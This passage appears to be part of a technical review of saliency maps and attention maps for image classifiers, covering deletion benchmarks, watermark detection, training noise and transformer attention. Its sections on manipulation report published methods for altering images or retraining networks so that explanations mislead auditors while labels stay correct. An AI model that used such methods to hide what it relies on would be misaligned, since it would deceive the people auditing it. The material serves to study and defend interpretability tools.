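$$\text{CCS}=\text{AUC}_\alpha\big[P_A(x_\alpha)-P_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the picture with the fraction $\alpha$ of pixels that the map ranks highest removed, and AUC is the area under the curve as $\alpha$ grows. If the map marks the pixels that favour $B$, deleting them lowers $P_B$ relative to $P_A$ and raises the score.

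The two-pixel model of dogs and cats from the mathematical section shows why the new measure is an improvement. Its scores were $3a+b$ for "dog" and $3a-b$ for "cat", with $a=1$ and $b=0.2$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers both scores by 3 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, while setting $b$ to zero makes the two probabilities equal. A map that marks $b$ therefore does better on the new measure, whereas a map that marks $a$ would do better on a test of the dog score alone.

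The measure doesn't involve retraining, so it is exposed to the problem Hooker and colleagues found with damaged pictures. Elisha and colleagues report similar trends when they blurred the pixels or replaced them with noise instead of blacking them out, so their results are less likely to depend on the colour black. However, a blurred picture is also unlike the training data.

They also sorted the ImageNet classes into broader groups to test explanations of both fine and coarse distinctions. A map that marks fur texture may help explain why a classifier labels a picture a husky rather than a shih-tzu, but be irrelevant to why it labels it a dog rather than a cat.

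### Watermarks revealed by many maps together

A single map can be noisy, and a fault that affects one picture in ten is easy to miss. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, therefore summarise the maps of many pictures in a table. A separate program first divides each picture into named parts, such as "eyes" and "hooves". The average map value of part $i$ is

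$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y}M_i(x,y)\,A(x,y)$$

where $A$ is the saliency map, $M_i$ is 1 inside the part and 0 outside it, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the part. Hinns and Martens rank the parts of each picture by the size of this average and then average the ranks over all the pictures. Naming the parts allows them to combine watermarks that appear in different places, which a method that groups maps by the position of their bright areas would treat as separate patterns.

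Researchers trained a series of networks on pictures of horses and zebras, adding a watermark to a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They varied the proportion of watermarked zebras between networks and made maps with a version of LRP. The watermark clearly stood out in the summaries once about 15 per cent of the zebra pictures had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, the watermark had an average rank of about 2.3 among twelve parts, but accuracy on watermarked and clean test pictures differed by only 3.6 points.

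As watermarks became more common, the rank levelled off at about 1.5, while the gap in accuracy grew to 50 percentage points. By then the network had learned only the watermark and classified every picture without one as a horse.

This is good evidence that maps can reveal a spurious feature, and the proportions are realistic. In a 2019 study cited by Hinns and Martens, Lapuschkin and colleagues found watermarks on about 20 per cent of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection. Networks trained on such data can learn to rely on the watermark.

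Hinns and Martens gave the program a list of twelve parts to look for, with "watermark" in place of "neck", so the experiment doesn't show that a user would find a watermark without suspecting one. The program can also choose the parts itself, but then the result depends on whether it recognises the watermark as a separate object. Hinns and Martens note that wrong labels, missed objects and parts that are too large or too small make the tables less useful.

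They also used photographs in which each action goes with a setting, such as climbing with rock walls and fishing with water. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one that had also seen the actions in other settings. In all three classes they examined, the person ranked higher for the network with more varied training, and rock and water generally became less important. The maps therefore changed as expected with better training data, but the person was the most influential part in only one of the six summaries.

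Another of their results is less secure. They found that the eyes were the most important part of a Chihuahua for an ordinary network trained on ImageNet. But their maps came from deep Taylor decomposition, one of the methods that lose information about the class according to Sixt and colleagues, so the eyes might have ranked first for any other breed. Hinns and Martens found that six methods largely agreed about the Chihuahua, but they warn that this agreement can be misleading because parts that the program detects more often tend to rank higher.

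### Comparison with radiologists

A team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta compared seven common saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions that doctors often diagnose from X-rays, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. According to Applied Radiology's *Approach to Demystifying Black Box AI Needs More Work* (2022), the maps were consistently worse than the radiologists at locating the disease. Rajpurkar concluded that the maps, which some clinics already used for quality assurance, are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions made by an AI model".

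Comparing saliency maps with expert annotations measures whether the maps are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the network. Zhou and colleagues describe a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its X-rays. A larger share of patients have cancer there than at a general hospital, so a network trained on X-rays from both places could learn to rely on the stamp. A faithful map would then highlight the corner and score poorly against a radiologist's outline of the tumour, while a map that highlighted the tumour would score well and hide the network's fault.

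A network can also use the right part of the picture without using all of it. A classifier trained only to detect whether a disease is present does not necessarily need the entire lesion. Suppose that a lesion fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the network recognises it by its border. A perfectly faithful map would mark only the 36 border pixels. If we measure overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area, that map scores only 0.36 against an expert's annotation of the whole lesion.

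A poor score can therefore mean that the map is wrong, that the network relied on something unexpected, or that it needed less of the picture than a doctor would mark. Planted features help separate these cases because the researcher controls what the network can use. But if a clinic wants the map to point to the disease, a map that misses the lesion fails at that task, even if it accurately shows what the network used.

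### What the benchmarks imply about wrong predictions

None of the planted-feature and deletion benchmarks above tests whether maps differ between pictures that a network labels correctly and those it labels wrongly. Some deliberately exclude mistakes. Yang and Kim averaged their map values over correctly classified pictures only, so that the classifier's errors wouldn't count against the saliency methods. Zhou and colleagues restricted their main comparison to networks that were more than 95 per cent accurate. These choices are sensible for testing faithfulness, but they provide no effect size for the difference between maps for right and wrong answers, which matters most to someone who wants to catch errors.

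The results give reason to doubt rules such as "distrust the label if the map marks something other than the object". The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on digits were almost always right, but their gradient maps regularly marked the irrelevant pattern, so anyone who applied the rule would have rejected many correct answers.

The rule can also miss errors. When Hinns and Martens's zebra network had learned only the watermark, it labeled zebras as horses if the watermark was missing. To explain these mistakes, a map would have to mark the empty corner. Zhou and colleagues found that maps are often worse at showing a missing watermark than a visible one, so maps for these wrong answers would probably be less informative than maps for watermarked zebras, which the network labels correctly. These studies did not test that prediction directly.

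## How maps change under small changes to the image or the model

Many saliency maps can change a great deal while the network's answer stays the same. Researchers have altered a photograph of a dog almost imperceptibly so that its map looked like the map of a cat picture. They have also retrained networks so that the maps highlight the border of the picture, which lowered accuracy by at most about three points.

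An explanation is robust if it stays nearly the same when the image or the model changes in ways that leave the prediction nearly unchanged. If $f$ is the network's output and $h$ the map, the map is fragile when a small change from $x$ to $x'$ gives

$$f(x')\approx f(x)\quad\text{but}\quad h(x')\not\approx h(x)$$

A prediction is robust if small changes to the picture don't alter the label. This is different from the stability of the map, which can stay much the same even when the label changes. When Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph slightly so that the classifier labeled it "airliner", the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" remained stable.

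### A constant added to every picture

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, kept the network's answers exactly the same. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel. To compensate, they changed the bias, a constant that each unit in the first layer adds to its weighted sum:

$$b_2=b_1-w^{\top}m$$

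Here $w$ is the unit's list of weights and $m$ is the constant picture added to every image, in this case −1 at every pixel. Each unit then computes the same number as before, so the two networks give the same output for every digit, and both are 98.3 per cent accurate.

The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. For example, if the first network's score is $2x$ and the pixel $x$ is 0, gradient times input is 0. The second network receives the pixel shifted to −1 and computes $2x+2$. Its score is also 0, but its gradient times input is −2.

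Integrated gradients passed or failed depending on the baseline. The maps from before and after the shift matched with a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data. They differed with a baseline of zeros, because zero stands for black before the shift and white after it, so the second map compares the digit with a white image.

Some shifts change the maps even with a black baseline. Kindermans and colleagues designed one from a hand-drawn cat, limited to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, one version of LRP, and integrated gradients with either baseline. PatternAttribution was unaffected because it takes its reference point from how the data vary. Normalising the data first would undo these shifts, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that other transformations could still affect the maps.

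### Imperceptible changes to one picture

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and looked for small changes to 512 ImageNet pictures that would disrupt the saliency map but keep the label. The network had classified all 512 correctly. In their examples, no pixel value changed by more than 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. For a picture correctly labelled "trailer truck", they moved the highlight from the truck to a cloud above it.

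Even random changes of this size left, on average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most highlighted pixels in the top 1,000, whether the map came from the gradient, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. The visible change was smaller than this figure suggests. A thousand pixels are only about 2 per cent of a 224 by 224 picture, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. Their deliberate changes disrupted the maps far more and shifted the centre of the highlighting. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

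The predicted labels in this experiment were correct before and after the change, which is another reason not to distrust a label just because its saliency map misses the object.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a picture can be altered to produce a map chosen in advance. Working with pairs of ImageNet pictures and the network VGG-16, they altered one picture so that its map imitated the other's. They did this for 100 pictures with each of six methods. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, and their maps closely resembled the chosen ones. The network's label never changed, and its output typically changed by about 0.001. In one case the map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated". Results were comparable on three other networks.

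Guided backpropagation was one of the six methods that Dombrowski and colleagues tested. Nie and colleagues had found that its map of a panda hardly changed when they altered the image to change the network's label, but Dombrowski and colleagues searched for alterations that change the map itself. A method's maps can therefore be easy to manipulate even if they depend little on what the network has learned.

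Pachl, Langer and colleagues surveyed work up to March 2024 in *A View on Vulnerabilites* and report that most attacks of this kind require knowing the network's weights and the explanation method. An outsider who uploads a photograph usually knows neither, but a developer or a malicious insider may know both.

### How a gradient turns while the score stays the same

A function of two pixels is enough to show the cause. Let the score be the larger of the two values, which a ReLU network can compute exactly:

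$$S(x,y)=\max(x,y)=y+\text{ReLU}(x-y)$$

At (1.01, 1.00) the score is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (1.00, 1.01) the score is again 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). All the credit has moved from one pixel to the other, although each pixel changed by only 0.01.

The points where this function has the same score form a line with a sharp corner, and the gradient always stands at right angles to that line. In a picture with many pixels, the points with equal score form a surface, and the gradient turns quickly wherever the surface bends sharply. Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound for networks that use softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU:

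$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A large $\beta$ makes the function almost identical to a ReLU, and a small one makes the bend gentler. Let $h$ be the gradient rescaled to length one, and let $p$ and $q$ be two nearby pictures with the same score. If the gradient never gets too close to zero in that neighbourhood, then

$$\lVert h(p)-h(q)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)\le\beta\,C\,d(p,q)$$

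where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface, $d(p,q)$ the distance along the surface, and $C$ a constant that depends on the weights. Two pictures can look alike and still be far apart along a folded surface, in which case the bound allows very different maps.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that saliency maps are easier to change when the picture has more pixels. A small change $\delta$ to the picture changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Take a score $g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a curved function of a weighted sum. If all $d$ weights are equal and the weight vector has length one, changing every pixel value by $\epsilon$ changes the sum by $\epsilon\sqrt d$. That is $10\epsilon$ for 100 pixel values but about $388\epsilon$ for the 150,528 values of an ordinary colour picture. In their tests, the small CIFAR-10 pictures were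 harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

This model shows how tiny changes add up, but not how the highlight moves, because all its slopes change by the same factor and the rescaled map stays the same. The change that most affects the slopes also affects the score. Deeper networks combine many such sums, so the directions that disturb the map can differ from those that disturb the prediction.

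Ghorbani and colleagues don't attribute this fragility to a fault in the saliency methods. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both pictures, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both exact in the two-pixel example. A fragile map can therefore be faithful. Users misinterpret it by reading it as a description of the picture in general, when it holds only for an extremely small region around that picture.

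### Retraining a model to change its maps

Changing the model affects the maps of every image at once. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) further trained three ImageNet networks to make their maps misleading while keeping their labels correct. The share of images whose top label was correct fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the network and the manipulation.

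In one version, the researchers tried to make the maps highlight the frame of the picture wherever the object was. With ResNet50, this worked for Grad-CAM on 97.3 per cent of 10,000 new pictures by their own criterion, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 74.2 per cent. On the other two networks, it worked for 89.2 and 81.8 per cent of the pictures. Grad-CAM had passed the weight randomization test, so passing that test doesn't protect a method against deliberate manipulation.

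Another version swapped the maps of two classes. Heo and colleagues assembled pictures that contained both an elephant and a fire engine, and retrained VGG19 until the LRP map for each class resembled the original map for the other. The swap worked on about 95 per cent of 200 test pictures with VGG19, but almost never with DenseNet121. Rudin's comparison of maps for two classes would not expose the swap, because the two maps still differ clearly.

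Heo and colleagues tested whether the retrained network had begun to use different parts of the picture, in which case its new maps could be right. They disrupted parts of each picture in the order given by a map and tracked the prediction. When the order came from the original map, the predictions of the original and retrained DenseNet121 changed almost identically. Following the manipulated map's order affected both networks' predictions less than following a random order. The retrained network therefore still relied on much the same regions as the original, and its new maps were wrong.

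Comparing maps from several methods may reveal some manipulation, because manipulating one method's maps does not always carry over to another's. When a model was retrained to move Grad-CAM's highlighting to the frame of the image, the LRP maps met the criterion for the same shift in fewer than 6 per cent of images. Retraining to manipulate the LRP maps carried over to Grad-CAM more often, in up to 42 per cent of images.

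*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why such retraining works. Realistic pictures occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. One can freely choose a function's slopes at right angles to that surface without changing its values on it. For example, if two neighbouring pixels $x$ and $y$ always have the same value in real data, the scores $2x$, $2y$ and $x+y$ agree on every real picture, but their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Srinivas and Fleuret describe a different manipulation, which adds the same function to every score, and computing maps from probabilities defeats it. That wouldn't help here, because one can choose the slopes of the probabilities just as freely. An auditor who tests a model only on real pictures and reads only its maps could miss the manipulation, which matters where the law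 requires an explanation of decisions.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

Maps also vary without any manipulation. Training starts from random weights and presents the pictures in random order, so two runs with the same data and settings produce different networks. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes. Their accuracy ranged only from 87.4 to 89.1 per cent. For each picture, the researchers calculated the average map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio:

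$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

If a pixel has the values 3 and 1 in two runs, the mean is 2, the deviation is 1, and the ratio of mean to deviation is 2. If the values are 3 and −1, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio below 1 means that the deviation between runs is larger than the mean. The table gives average ratios for three types of network.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
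|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad (on integrated gradients) | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Only Grad-CAM scored above 1. Its ratio may be inflated, because its usual last step removes negative values, so the remaining values can't cancel in the average. Random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.73. Woerl and colleagues also looked at the maps themselves and found fewer differences with Grad-CAM, but still enough to suggest different interpretations of the same image. For one photograph of a golf ball, the gradient maps of some networks barely overlapped with the average map, though the researchers chose that example for its variability.

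When all the networks started from the same weights, the ratio for the gradient rose only from 0.694 to 0.830, so the random order of the pictures matters too. In tests on pictures of clothing, wider networks gave more consistent maps, while greater depth and nonlinear steps such as ReLUs made the maps less consistent.

These differences don't prove that the maps are wrong. Networks with equal accuracy may have learned to use different features of a dog, and faithful maps should then differ. The networks may also disagree about individual cases. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports a related effect from changing the metric, the rule for measuring how far apart data points are. Classifiers that use different metrics may perform similarly without having interchangeable explanations, and they can disagree on individual decisions. The variation is most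 serious for a scientist who wants to use a map to learn which features of a tissue sample predict a disease, because a map from a single network partly reflects chance events in its training.

### Smoothing and its costs

The curvature bound suggests computing the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus with a small $\beta$ in place of ReLUs, while the original network still makes the predictions. In the two-pixel example with $\beta=1$, the gradients become (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502), so the map barely changes. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this method largely restored the original maps of manipulated images. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps still had some effect, but the resulting maps matched their targets less closely.

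SmoothGrad gave similar protection. For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging gradients over a particular kind of noise is the same as using softplus. SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, and softplus needs one. Retraining attacks also reduced accuracy more when they targeted SmoothGrad. Heo and colleagues could get convincingly misleading SmoothGrad maps from VGG19 only by giving up around 10 points of top-five accuracy, the share of pictures whose right label is among the network's five best guesses.

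Smoothing can make a map less faithful to the original model. At (1.01, 1.00), the original score depends only on the first pixel, but the smoothed map divides the credit almost equally between the two pixels. The map describes a different function, which gives a score of 1.70 there instead of 1.01. Dombrowski and colleagues mention that with a small $\beta$, gradient maps resemble those of guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. Sixt and colleagues found that the versions of these methods they tested respond little to the class, so smoothing might make maps more stable by making them less class-specific. Dombrowski and colleagues didn't test this.

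Smoothing doesn't remove every kind of instability either. SmoothGrad responds to a constant shift as the underlying method does, and in the table above it scores no better than integrated gradients alone. Averaging the maps of many separately trained networks reduces the differences between runs. With 30 networks, the signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of about $\sqrt{30}$, or 5.5, which would bring the ResNet18 gradient from 0.589 to about 3.2. But the user has to train 30 networks, and the average map doesn't explain any one of them.

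Adversarial training does not fully protect saliency maps from manipulation. Heo and colleagues retrained an adversarially trained ResNet50 and still moved its Grad-CAM highlighting to the frame of the image. The network continued to resist attacks on its label, although adversarial training had already lowered its accuracy on unaltered images. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest limiting a network's nonlinearity during training as a defence, but they did not test this.

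### Robust maps and advice on changing a decision

Some users want an explanation to show them how to get a different decision, which researchers call recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method can always provide recourse and also be robust. Its example is a website that rejects profile photographs with too little contrast between the person and the background. A useful map would show which parts to lighten and which to darken.

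They call a method recourse sensitive if its map $\varphi_f(x)$ always points towards some input that would satisfy the user, whenever such an input is within reach:

$$\varphi_f(x)=\alpha\,(y-x),\qquad \alpha>0,\quad \lVert y-x\rVert\le\delta,\quad u_f(x,y)\ge\tau$$

Here $y$ is the changed input, $\delta$ the largest change the user can make, $u_f$ the benefit of moving from $x$ to $y$, and $\tau$ the benefit the user needs. The arrow can point in any satisfactory direction, and its length doesn't matter. Robust here means continuous, so the map must not jump as the input changes gradually.

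Under three mild conditions, the theorem shows that there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust. First, the benefit of a change must depend only on the model's outputs before and after it. Second, for some starting output, the user must be dissatisfied without a change but satisfied after a possible one. Third, the permitted inputs must include a line segment longer than $\delta$ along which the user can move.

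The model $f(x)=x^2$ shows why. Suppose a user needs to increase the output by at least 0.5 and can change $x$ by at most 1. Moving right works if $x \ge -0.25$, because $(x+1)^2-x^2=2x+1$, and moving left works if $x \le 0.25$. The map must therefore be negative below −0.25, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.25, where only moving right works. If the map has no jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives the user no direction, even though moving either way would work. SmoothGrad gives $2x$ for this model, so it fails only at $x=0$.

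The profile photographs behave the same way, because the website's score is the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. When the two are about equal, making the background either darker or lighter would raise the score. For one such picture, the maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were zero everywhere, and those from LIME and SHAP were also flat and gave no usable direction.

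The theorem proves only that some models make recourse and robustness incompatible. With two classes and no restrictions on what the user may change, both are possible if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Each rejected input then has a single nearest acceptable one, which moves gradually as the input does. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but deep networks rarely will. Fokkema and colleagues suggest showing several possible changes instead of one, so that the explanation doesn't have to jump between them. They would put recourse before robustness if users had to choose.

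The theorem does not affect the use of saliency maps to look for a watermark, because a developer doing that doesn't need recourse. Heat maps without signs also could not meet the theorem's standard in any case.

### Maps that change too much or too little

A saliency map can change even though the model's behaviour has not, as in the manipulated photographs. It can also stay the same when the behaviour changes, as with guided backpropagation when random weights replaced the trained ones. A method can easily avoid one of these faults if it is allowed the other. For example, a map that never changed would be perfectly robust, but it would miss every change in the model's behaviour.

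Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, therefore measure both. Consistency is the similarity of two maps when an everyday change, such as a mirror image or a different contrast, leaves the label the same. Sensitivity is their dissimilarity when the label changes, either because the picture changed or because the network is at a different stage of training. The combined score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{COSE}=\frac{2\times\text{consistency}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

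A map that never changed would have a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its combined score would be 0. Grad-CAM scored highest in most of the experiments, which covered seven methods and five image datasets. However, Daroya and colleagues note that its maps varied too little on datasets with very similar classes, such as bird species. Marques's example of a Labrador that a network mistook for a beagle also involves similar classes.

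The score is based on the assumption that a map should change whenever the label does, but a faithful map doesn't have to. In the dog-and-cat model from the mathematical section, the label flipped while the gradients of both class scores correctly stayed the same.

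## Attention maps in vision transformers and vision-language models

Most of the experiments so far used convolutional networks. Vision transformers instead compute attention weights, which set how much each part of the picture contributes to the next step. An attention map displays these weights over the picture, so it seems to offer an explanation without a separate saliency method. The basic map doesn't depend on a target class, so for a given picture it is the same whether it is used to explain the score for "dog" or for "cat". In models that answer questions about pictures, attention often falls on the relevant region even when the answer is wrong.

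### From patches to attention weights

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches. With 16-by-16-pixel patches, a 224-by-224-pixel picture becomes a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, which also encodes the patch's position. It adds one more token, the classification token, which belongs to no patch. After the last layer, a linear classifier computes all the class scores from this token alone.

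Tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token, all of them lists of numbers. It then multiplies each query by every key, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one:

$$A=\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\Big),\qquad O=AV$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query. Each row of $A$ contains the weights that one token gives to all the tokens, and $O$ contains the weighted averages of the values.

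Suppose the classification token attends to three patches, the dot products of its query with their keys are 4, 2 and 0, and $d$ is 4. Dividing by $\sqrt{d} = 2$ gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention map would show the first patch as by far the brightest.

That patch's effect on the answer also depends on its value. Suppose each unit of weight on the first patch adds 3 to both the dog score and the cat score, each unit on the second adds 2 to the dog score only, and the third adds nothing. The first patch then contributes 2.0 to both scores, and the second contributes 0.49 to the dog score. "Dog" wins by 0.49 entirely because of the second patch, although the first received two thirds of the attention. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, also notes that a token can receive high attention without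 being important for the final class.

A real network repeats this step many times. The base-size vision transformer has 12 blocks, each with 12 separate sets of attention weights called heads, so one image produces 144 attention matrices. Between attention steps, small networks process each token separately, and skip connections carry tokens past each step. Anyone who wants one map has to pick a matrix or combine several.

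### One map for every label

A raw attention map shows the weights of the classification token in one block, often the last. Rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines all the blocks. In the notation of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, it averages the $H$ heads of each block, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connections, and multiplies the results:

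$$\hat A^{(b)}=I+\frac{1}{H}\sum_h A^{(b,h)},\qquad \text{rollout}=\hat A^{(1)}\hat A^{(2)}\cdots\hat A^{(B)}$$

For example, a network might have two blocks and two patches, one showing an ear and the other grass. In block 1, the one closest to the output, the classification token gives 0.8 of its attention to the ear and 0.2 to the grass. In block 2, the classification token attends equally to both patches, the ear token attends equally to itself and the grass, and the grass token attends only to itself. Rollout gives the ear 1.7 and the grass 1.3. The grass has a larger share than in block 1 because the ear token already contains information from the grass.

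Raw attention maps and rollout don't use class scores. The network computes all its attention weights before the classification head produces any scores, so each method gives the same map for an image whichever label the user asks about. In Rudin's comparison, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" would be identical, however well the model distinguished the two. Randomizing the classification head's weights would change the scores but not affect either kind of map.

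Chefer and colleagues add that rollout doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, so contributions that should cancel can add up to a bright patch. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), another review, also describes rollout maps as noisy and class-agnostic. It attributes this partly to rollout ignoring skip connections, but the identity matrix in the formula is there to account for them.

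### Adding class gradients

Chefer and colleagues make the map class-specific by weighting the attention matrices. For a target class $t$, they compute the gradient $\nabla A$ of the network's output for $t$ with respect to every attention weight. They also compute a relevance $R$ for each weight with a version of LRP, again for class $t$. They multiply the two, discard negative products, average over the heads and combine the blocks as rollout does:

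$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\frac{1}{H}\sum_h\big(\nabla A^{(b,h)}\odot R^{(b,h)}\big)^{+},\qquad C=\bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the map is the row of $C$ that belongs to the classification token. In the three-patch example, the gradients are (3, 2, 0) for "dog" and (3, 0, 0) for "cat", so the second patch appears only in the map for "dog". The first patch can appear in both maps because the method isn't contrastive.

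They tested the method on a base-size vision transformer and the 50,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set. They masked between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the average accuracy over that range. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first and stay high when the least relevant are. They also measured how well the maps overlapped with object outlines in 4,276 annotated pictures. The table gives the results in per cent. The masking tests used maps for the predicted class.

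| Map | Accuracy, most relevant masked first | Accuracy, least relevant masked first | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

The new method did best on all three measures, but it beat rollout by only three points in one masking test and one point in the other. Even a map with no class information, such as rollout's, can therefore do well on these tests, probably because most ImageNet pictures show one main object. The masked pictures are also unlike the training data, and overlap with an object's outline measures only plausibility.

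The evidence that the method separates classes comes mainly from example images with two objects, where it highlighted each object in turn. Grad-CAM's maps also differed between the classes, but Chefer and colleagues found them unconvincing. Grad-CAM must be adapted for networks without convolutional layers, and its good results in earlier benchmarks may not carry over to transformers.

### The dispute over attention in text models

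Language researchers had already debated whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found across a variety of language tasks that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions. If a model could have given the same answer while attending to other words, it is doubtful that the words it did attend to explain that answer.

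Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on how explanation is defined and that a test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones to see whether attention matters for the task. The second measures how much the weights vary between training runs that differ only by chance. The third is a diagnostic that uses frozen attention weights from trained models, and the fourth trains a complete model to attend differently while making the same predictions. Alternative weights did poorly on the diagnostic even when they were reliable, so the learned weights contained information that the alternatives lacked.

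The disagreement is partly about method. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) notes the objection that changing attention weights without retraining the rest of the model can bias the test. Comparing attention with gradients is also less informative than it seems, since gradients are themselves a flawed measure of importance. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should prefer attention to saliency methods designed to produce them. This is a weaker objection for images, where many of those methods have failed basic tests.

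The experiments were on text, and those of Wiegreffe and Pinter used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Their results are weak evidence about vision transformers. The point about alternative weights still applies, because it follows from the formula. If two patches of plain fur have the same value, weights of 0.6 and 0.1 give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.6, so a map that highlights only one of the patches is partly arbitrary.

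Attention matters in a vision transformer because a patch can influence the classification token only through it. Every other step processes each token separately. Low attention along every route therefore limits a patch's influence, unless its value vectors are very large. High attention allows a patch to influence the classification token but doesn't prove that it did.

### Attention in models that answer questions about pictures

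A vision-language model combines an image encoder, usually a vision transformer, with a language model. The encoder's output becomes a series of image tokens, which the language model processes together with the question before it generates an answer one token at a time. Researchers make a map from the attention weights from an answer token to the image tokens. The map depends on the question, but the model computes the weights for the first answer token before it selects that token, so this map, too, is the same for "yes" and "no".

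Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, found that four vision-language models attended similarly strongly to the location of the answer whether they answered correctly or not. They tested BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL on 4,370 questions from TextVQA about writing in photographs, all with known answer locations. Some tokens attract attention whatever the question, so they divided the attention for each question by the attention for an instruction to describe the image in general. They then compared the total inside the box around the answer with the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere in the picture. The ratio was significantly above 1 in most layers of all four models.

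Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found the same pattern with VisualCOT, a dataset in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. In several families of models, the deeper layers gave more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the picture, even when the answer was wrong. For right and wrong answers together, they also measured how often a random patch of evidence received more attention than a random patch from elsewhere, which would be 50 per cent by chance. Across six models, attention averaged over the first half of the layers scored 51 to 73 per cent, and attention averaged over the second half scored 66 to 80 per cent. When they used annotated examples to choose a few layers and removed isolated bright spots from the maps, the scores were 79 to 85 per cent. How good an attention map looks therefore depends a lot on which layers researchers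 choose and how they choose them.

Other studies did find a difference between right and wrong answers. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. On average, 13.1 per cent of the attention between image patches passed through the relevant region for correct answers, compared with 4.2 per cent for incorrect ones. Object size could explain part of this gap, since small objects cover fewer patches and are also harder to recognise.

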